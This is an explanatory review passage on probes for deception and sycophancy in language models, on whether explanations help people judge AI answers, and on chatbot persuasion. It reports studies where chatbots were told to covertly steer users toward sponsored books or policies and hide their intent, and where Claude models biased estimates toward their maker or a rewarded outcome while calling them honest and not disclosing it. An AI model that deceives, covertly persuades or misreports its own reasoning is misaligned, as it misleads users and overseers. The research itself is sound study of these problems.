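A warning that a model is deceiving its user would be more valuable than a guess about the user's age, but it is harder to build. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations on a small Llama model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. For the deception probe, they gave the model the same unfinished sentence, such as one about the reclassification of Pluto, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to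 be deceptive. The probe received only the activations for the sentence, so it couldn't simply detect the word "deceptive" in the instruction.

In the sycophancy examples, a supposed geography professor told the model that Bishkek is in Germany. The model agreed in the sycophantic reply and said the city is in Kyrgyzstan in the candid one. The candid examples also included some where the professor was right and the model agreed, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect agreement rather than sycophancy.

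Researchers need to choose examples this carefully because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups, which may not be what they intended. Earlier probes for truth failed on sentences containing "not", which suggests they had learned something that only accompanied truth in their training examples. Bajwa and Poesio therefore relied mainly on tests with unfamiliar material, such as role-played characters with a reason to lie.

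For deception and high-stakes situations, the researchers found that a direction fitted to separate the examples detected the behaviour best, while the difference between the two groups' average activations worked better for steering. For sycophancy it was the other way round. The dashboard's reading and control probes showed a similar split. A probe can therefore detect a behaviour very well without identifying the part of the internal state that most affects the answer.

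Even a perfect deception probe would miss ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date that the model learned from its training text.

### What the readout leaves open

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. Activations represent the text the model is reading, and a person's age may be easy to infer from that text even if they have asked only for the capital of Germany. For example, some of Cheng and colleagues' probes predicted, from Llama's activations, the scores that Google's Gemini had given the user. Llama has no access to Gemini's assumptions, so those probes must have relied on features of the question that both models could read.

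Steering provides better evidence because it shows that changing a model's activations changes its answer. But an influence that appears when researchers change the activations by a large amount may have been too weak to matter in a particular person's conversation. To find out, they would have to remove the information from that conversation's activations and see whether the answer changed, much as ContextCite removes source passages.

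Researchers also choose what a probe can report. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary gender category because their artificial conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation, and they never checked the probe's guesses about socioeconomic status against participants' real circumstances. Cheng and colleagues expected a model steered to see users as wanting objectivity to be less sycophantic, but its answers became vaguer and more hedged, which they count as a form of sycophancy. So a dashboard label may not describe what the underlying direction does. If the chatbot's advice depends on something without a label, such as how anxious the person sounds, the dashboard will show nothing unusual.

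People can check a guess about their own age but not a reading of "deception: 3%", for which they would have to trust the company that trained the probe, chose the examples and decided when to show the result. Outsiders can build such tools only for models whose activations they can access, which excludes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the dashboard, "85%" is the probe's confidence in its guess about the user, but people already disagree about what confidence figures mean and could easily take it as confidence in the answer.

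Examining a model's internal workings may also add less than one would hope. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations by changing details of the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted. Interpretability tools, which analyse those workings, brought no detectable improvement over using the transcript alone. Someone who suspects that a chatbot's guess about their age or income has shaped its advice can run a small version of this test without such tools, by stating a different age or income in a new chat.

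## Do written explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A visible mistake in the reasons given for a wrong answer can help a person reject it, whether or not those reasons reflect how the AI reached the answer. But reasons can also make a wrong answer sound well argued. In the Theta experiment, giving reasons led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Researchers had found much the same pattern before ChatGPT existed.

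### Findings from before ChatGPT

Earlier studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT).

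Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or, for the LSAT, up to two sentences arguing for the recommended answer. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time.

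Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, they helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, they didn't hurt people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes without help. Highlights chosen by a person were no more useful than the AI's own.

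Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people ignore explanations when checking one takes as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments in which 731 people tried to find which of four possible exits was the true exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

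The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Without the route, people had to solve a long maze to check the AI's suggestion. With it, they only had to check whether the route crossed a wall. The same route written out as "left, up, right" was no better than no explanation, presumably because it took so much work to follow.

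People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Evidently, people will check an explanation when checking is easy or more money depends on the answer, so overreliance is not a fixed habit. But the researchers designed the mazes so that every error was visible, and a chatbot's errors are seldom that easy to see.

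### An explanation that the reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In a maze task, for example, a person who sees only the exit the AI chose must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a route, the person can accept the exit when the route is legal and solve the maze only when it isn't. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

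Most explanations don't let readers check whether an AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight shows what the AI relied on, but not whether the label is right. If someone asks where Einstein was born, however, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia would look the same but let the reader check the answer.

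Bad reasons don't prove that an answer is wrong, either. If an explanation describes a route that goes through a wall, a legal route may still exist. A reader who notices the flaw may reject a right answer, and even a careful reader has to work out the answer from scratch.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and confidence also outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and already knew how the studies had turned out.

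They also argue that, for a single decision, whether the reader can check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. Someone may guess the answer to a puzzle and work out a proof afterwards. The proof still shows that the answer is right, even though they didn't find it that way. Similarly, a reasoning trace may leave out a planted hint but still contain a sum that the reader can check.

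The person with the headache can check only part of an explanation. Suppose the chatbot says this is probably a migraine because the pain built up slowly. The person knows how the pain began, so they would notice if the chatbot had assumed a slow onset they never mentioned. But they can't check the medical rule that links a slow onset to a migraine.

The layout of an explanation can make checking easier. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find errors in worked solutions to school maths problems. People who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of the errors. Those who stepped through the same reasoning as a diagram detected 85.6% and were about seven seconds faster per problem. However, 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error and people knew to look for mistakes,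 so the study provides little evidence about false alarms or about readers who aren't suspicious.

Readers who agree with an answer may not check the reasoning carefully. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning with planted errors and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. People who agreed more detected fewer errors. Missing steps were hard to notice, possibly because readers filled them in without realising.

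### Arguing for and against an answer

A two-sided explanation argues both for and against an answer, so someone who can't verify one argument might still learn something by comparing it with the other. Fok and Weld offer a possible reason this might work, which they didn't test. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, seeing the route to one exit hardly helps, but seeing the shortest route to each would settle it.

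Bansal and colleagues had already tried an early form of the idea, in which the AI highlighted both the positive and the negative words in a review. In a pilot, this seemed to reduce overreliance, but people did slightly worse overall than with one-sided highlights. The researchers then had the AI show both sides only when its confidence was low. People became less likely to follow these low-confidence recommendations, but their decisions were no more accurate, perhaps because doubting the AI didn't help them find the right answer.

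Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested two-sided explanations from a chatbot in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave 80 people, in five groups of 16, claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, half of which were true. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) used ten Wikipedia passages about each claim to write either an explanation of its verdict or two arguments, one that the claim was true and one that it was false.

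| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

The last column works like the acceptance gap, although only the groups with a one-sided explanation actually saw ChatGPT's verdict.

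When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read a one-sided explanation were less accurate than people who had no help. Two-sided explanations prevented much of this drop in accuracy, but people who read them also made more mistakes when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. At that rate, the percentages in the table imply that people would decide correctly about 69% of the time with two-sided explanations and 76% with one-sided ones. Two-sided explanations therefore look better when the AI is often wrong or when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

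Participants' comments suggest that in about 42% of cases they went with the more convincing side, which was not always the true one. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The supporting argument repeated this, while the opposing one correctly said he ranked fifth. Both sounded authoritative, and some people believed the false one.

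In another 27% of cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion because ChatGPT failed to argue the side it was given. That failure was a useful clue that the assigned side had a weak case. Readers might not get this clue from a newer model that can argue fluently for either side.

The Wikipedia passages did at least as well as the two-sided explanation, but people spent about 2.5 minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found something similar when people checked AI answers against a document. Those who saw only the most relevant passages were about as accurate as those who had the whole document, and faster. An AI-written explanation of whether the document supported the answer also saved time, but people relied on it too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

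### Five ways to present a hard science answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested two-sided explanations on answers that people were unlikely to be able to check. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

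There were five groups of about 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini. The other two read post-hoc explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One group's explanations gave arguments for the answer, and the other's gave arguments both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of the answers a person judged right that were actually wrong:

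false trust = wrong answers judged right ÷ all answers judged right

The table compares this measure with the acceptance gap, which follows from the acceptance rates they report.

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 16.0 points |
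| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 15.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 20.8 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 21.0 points |

False trust depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. If R1 had been right nine times in ten, and people had accepted right answers and wrong answers as often as they actually did, false trust would have been between 7% and 9% in every group, but the acceptance gap would not have changed.

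Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on an AI by whether its answer turned out to be right. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting its answer is sensible even when that answer is wrong. The objection is weaker in this experiment, because someone who accepted every answer would have been wrong half the time.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so the gap between the two was as wide as with the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but every kind of explanation reduced it compared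 with the answer alone.

The one-sided explanation comes closest to their description, since people accepted more wrong answers with it as well as more right ones. The two-sided explanation has one advantage over the trace, which is that people accepted fewer wrong answers with it. This matters most when a mistake could be serious.

The groups are too small for any of these rankings to be reliable. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so even if all the judgements were independent, each gap would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. The difference between the answer alone and the two best explanations could therefore be due to chance, and the difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation is too small to interpret.

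Participants also said how well they knew each problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, they judged most accurately with the two-sided explanation (64.0%), then the trace (61.7%). Most people asking a medical question are closer to the participants who said they couldn't solve the problem. Those participants judged slightly more accurately with the trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%), and were right only 46.7% of the time with the answer alone.

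### The explanation that people found most helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A model that had not produced the answers wrote the two highest-rated kinds afterwards. People rated the traces lowest, although they were the only kind R1 itself had written. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that readers' approval reflects how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model's reasoning.

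People judged answers less accurately when they rated the trace as helpful. In those cases, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

One possible reason is that a rambling or confused trace is a sign that the model had trouble with the question. The reported figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful ones. Users often see only a tidy summary, which could hide that sign.

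### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Two other experiments from 2026 reached very different results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and marital status. Participants predicted whether the person earned more than a certain amount or, in another version, whether a student would pass a class. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

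None of the explanations made people's decisions detectably more accurate. The neutral explanation clearly increased how often people followed the AI, and the persuasive one probably did too. The extremely persuasive one slowed people down and had less effect on how often they followed the AI, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off. In a follow-up analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than people who also saw an explanation.

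In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT running GPT-5. Students got 48.5% of the questions right when they saw only the answers and 72.5% when they also saw ChatGPT's explanations, more than the 60% ChatGPT got right itself.

| | Marusich and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
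|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting income or exam results from a few facts | LSAT questions with four options |
| Participants | Adults recruited online | Science and engineering students |
| AI's accuracy | About 67% to 76% | 60% |
| What the explanation covered | Reasons for the AI's prediction | Each of the four options |
| Effect on people's accuracy | None detected | Up by 24 points |

The tasks differ in whether a reader can check the answer. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can test an explanation against the text. But two people with the same age, education and marital status may have very different incomes, so no explanation based on those facts could let a reader verify a prediction of what someone earns. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations shouldn't help with the income task.

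The AI's accuracy also matters. In the income and exam task, the AI was right about seven times in ten. If an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong predictions slightly more often, their accuracy should rise, but probably too little to detect. The LSAT students had more room to improve, because those who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers. Explanations raised this to 89.2%. The share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one also rose, from 27.5% to 47.5%.

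About 16 of the 24 points therefore came from accepting more right answers, and 8 from correcting wrong ones. People who already accept most of what a chatbot tells them would gain less from the first effect. Even with explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The students may have been unusually good readers of explanations, since they had technical training and Cohen and colleagues paid them for each correct answer. But this can't be the whole reason, because other students from the same pool gained much less from LSAT explanations written by people, getting 55.5% of the questions right. The task and the AI's error rate were the same, so the explanations must have made much of the difference.

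Cohen and colleagues took the human explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where each had been written to support a particular option, even when that option was wrong. ChatGPT was instructed to describe in a sentence or two what each of the four options said and how it related to the argument in the question. The students could use these descriptions to compare the options, much as Fok and Weld's reader would compare the routes to three exits. When the AI chose the wrong option, its comment on the right one may have helped them see the mistake.

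Cohen and colleagues' other experiments fit this account. In one, 100 students worked on visual puzzles with help from an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Here the researchers told the AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain only the option it chose. Students who read its explanations corrected just 16.2% of its mistakes and did no better than those who saw only an answer. In another experiment with similar puzzles, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

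This comparison isn't conclusive, because the puzzles used pictures instead of words, an older model wrote the explanations, and each group had only 20 students. A better test would give people the same questions and AI answers, and vary only whether the explanations cover the chosen option or all the options.

For the person with the headache, an explanation of every option would briefly describe the signs of a migraine, a tension headache and a bleed on the brain. They still couldn't check the medical claims, but they could compare each description with their own symptoms. If the chatbot had wrongly answered that it was a migraine, they might notice that their headache came on suddenly, as in the description of a bleed.

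## Can people tell when a chatbot is persuading them?

An explanation that covers every option helps only if it treats the options fairly. A chatbot could describe one investment fund warmly and its rivals briefly and without enthusiasm, and a reader who knew nothing about the funds would probably not notice the difference.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move their savings into a fund, and the company that runs the chatbot earns commission on it.

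| | What the chatbot does | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives the main facts on both sides | "The fees are low, but the fund lost a third of its value in 2022." |
| Open persuasion | Argues for one side and makes this clear | "We earn commission on this fund, and I think you should buy it. Here's why." |
| Manipulation | Hides its aim or works around the person's judgement | "Looking at this neutrally, the low fees make it a sensible choice." |

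Researchers define persuasion and manipulation differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" for appeals to reason, manipulation and mixtures of the two, but notes that others reserve the word for appeals to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason.

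*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds problems with both of the usual tests for manipulation, whether the influence is hidden and whether it bypasses reasoning. Many people would call a chatbot manipulative if it made someone feel guilty until they donated to charity, even if it hid nothing. A one-sided list of true facts doesn't obviously bypass reasoning, because it gives the reader something to reason about. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists exaggerating one option's advantages and understating the other's among its opening examples of manipulation.

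Many definitions also depend on intent, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that intent is hard to apply to AI. A model might favour its maker's products because of something unplanned in its training, and this could cost a saver as much as a deliberate instruction would.

### How far a conversation can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further each persuader moved their ratings than an unrelated chat did.

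| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The AI figure is the average of two experiments. The canvassers took part in a third experiment, where the AI beat them by 5.9 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, the AI increased the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

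The AI did no better than the coached debaters when its messages had to be as short and slow as theirs. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

These people had agreed to spend time discussing a policy, which few chatbot users do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it had an opportunity in a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

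Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, though a more sensitive scale did detect a small effect. The covert chatbot mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and it never came up for 40% of the group. Even the people who did see it mentioned changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument.

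People in the covert group suspected slightly more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that few of them noticed. The open conversation raised this suspicion about 12 times as much, measured in standard deviations. People in the open conversation could evidently tell that the chatbot was arguing with them, but it still changed their minds.

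### Shopping with a persuasive chatbot

Shoppers who ask a chatbot for recommendations always give it an opening to persuade them, while a chatbot with a political aim has to wait for a suitable one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. Software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average.

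| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to pick sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

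Picking at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first made little difference, but people chose them nearly three times as often with a chatbot told to persuade them as with the search page. Five leading models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not clearly differ in persuasiveness. The warning and labels lowered the rate by about six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books far more often with it than with the search page.

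The researchers measured detection by asking people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books people named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot was told to persuade them, and 14.6% when it was also told to hide its intent. Those who did notice usually named sponsored books.

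The score of 35.1% is surprisingly low, given that labels identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, some people may have known which books were sponsored and still answered that they noticed no bias.

The strongest predictors of people's choices were caveats about the unsponsored books and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read them. The models also praised sponsored books lavishly, but this predicted choices less strongly. Provably false praise was rare, so someone who checked the descriptions for errors would have found few.

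People could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion had created real conviction. But most people in every condition took the dollar, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so perhaps they didn't much care which book they had chosen. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. People would probably think harder about where to put their savings than about which book to choose, but they would also find a fund harder to judge than a novel.

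### When every citation is correct

A persuasive answer may look unusually well supported, so an explanation that shows its evidence may not expose it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

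Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all settings.

But persuasion seems to depend more on the number of claims than on whether they are true. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate, but people still seem poor at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

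An answer can also steer the reader without any false claims. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on whether to buy a fund, five in favour and five against. A chatbot gives four in favour and one against. All five are true, and each has a link to a page that supports it, so the answer scores 100% on citation precision and recall. Those scores don't measure what it left out:

coverage gap = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included = 4/5 − 1/5 = 60 points

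A balanced answer would have a gap of zero. Suppose the reader starts undecided, and each favourable fact doubles their odds that the fund is a good choice, while each unfavourable one halves them. All ten facts would leave them at 50%, but the five in the answer raise the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The reader could open every link, find no errors, and still be much too confident.

The reader would need to know all ten facts, including the missing ones, to calculate the gap. The imbalance could also be accidental. Choosing five of the ten facts at random would give a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 21% of the time, so a single answer is weak evidence of deliberate steering.

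Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, used this kind of coverage gap to test 12 model configurations. They gave each model three facts for a decision and three against, then asked for two summaries, one neutral and one on behalf of an organisation with a goal such as attracting more students. The goal widened the average coverage gap by three points at most, so the models rarely dropped unfavourable facts. More often, they moved favourable facts earlier or used more positive words, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900.

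The four-to-one example may therefore exaggerate what models do with a short list of facts. A chatbot answering from the web also chooses what to search for, which gives it more chances to leave things out. Even an answer that leaves nothing out could favor one side through the order of its facts and kinder wording, and it would still pass the same citation checks.

Checking facts is more useful when a question has a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders leading people toward a wrong answer almost always made false statements. They relied on true but misleading statements alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, so misleading statements may be hard to detect even for someone looking for them.

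### Asking the chatbot about its own bias

People can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether it has left anything out or has an interest in the answer. Its operator may have told it to hide its aim, and it may have picked up tendencies in training that it doesn't report.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found such tendencies by changing one detail of a question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its maker, than in OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest on this question but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI.

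In another test, the user asked how many spots all the world's giraffes have, and said an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning began at 54 million and went down through 48 and 41 million to 36 million, while describing the estimate as honest. Someone who believed the summary would have been more confident in a biased number. A Qwen model given a similar question wrote openly that it was aiming to benefit the good cause. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

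In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed opinions on 220 questions without a right answer. They made six models choose a side on each question, then asked the same questions in new chats, posing as a user who leaned one way. Replies gave one-sided criticism of the user's view 46% of the time when the model had chosen the opposite side, compared with 16% when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of these critical replies, the model didn't say it had its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, while Muse Glimmer, a Meta model, never did. AI models did all the scoring, and a forced choice may not reflect a firm view.

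### Checks from the opposite side

A person can also test for steering without relying on the chatbot's own account of itself. They could ask "I'm keen to buy this fund. Is that wise?" and, in a new chat, "I'm inclined to avoid this fund. Is that wise?" If each reply agrees with the leaning in the question, the chatbot is probably being sycophantic. If both replies recommend the fund, either the evidence favours it or the chatbot is biased towards it, and the test can't show which.

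Pradhan and colleagues found that, on questions of public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own side. A person could look for a fixed preference by keeping the facts the same and changing only the company's name, as Betley and colleagues did. But they compared many replies to each version, and a difference between just two replies could easily be due to chance.

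Asking for the strongest case against the recommendation may be more useful. All six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study could argue either side at almost full strength, and their arguments showed little trace of the side they had chosen. For the fund, this request might bring out the four missing drawbacks. But a model can argue just as fluently for a bad position, and Si and colleagues found that readers of two-sided explanations often believed the more convincing side even when it was false. The opposing case therefore works better as a list of points to check than as a second opinion.

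A shopper can also ask for a different format, such as a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four short prompts on models whose operators had nudged them to recommend sponsored products. The best prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Tables may help because they give every option the same headings, which makes it harder to undersell one with a vague description. They would help less if the operator also chose which products or facts to include.

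Companies could disclose a chatbot's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot presented as part of a campaign for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points with no further disclosure and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI, which nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Everyone had been told that a campaign was involved, so knowing who was behind the chatbot evidently protected people less than knowing its instructions.

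This disclosure made people resist the chatbot's arguments in general, but didn't necessarily help them tell good arguments from bad ones. It also depends on the company being honest, and it can't reveal a tendency that came from training. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. Auditors could collect hundreds of answers, enough to tell a consistent preference from a four-to-one split that arose by chance.

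### Persuasion that leaves people better informed

Resisting persuasion isn't always good, because accurate arguments can correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. An AI told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, unlike the disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, possibly because that disclosure also revealed that the AI had been told to hide its goal, which gives people more reason to distrust it.

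*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes persuading people with reasons as generally acceptable because it respects their autonomy, though it can still cause harm. On this view, a chatbot that uses accurate evidence to talk someone out of a fraudulent investment helps them, and a warning that made them ignore the chatbot would hurt them.

This is a good reason not to treat all persuasion as a fault, but only if the facts are true and fairly chosen. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can persuade people to adopt false beliefs as well as to give them up. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that being corrected by a chatbot reduced people's belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

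## Do warnings and live labels protect people from manipulation?

Few people in the shopping experiment noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what they chose. A warning might work better if it described the manipulation itself or appeared as it happened.

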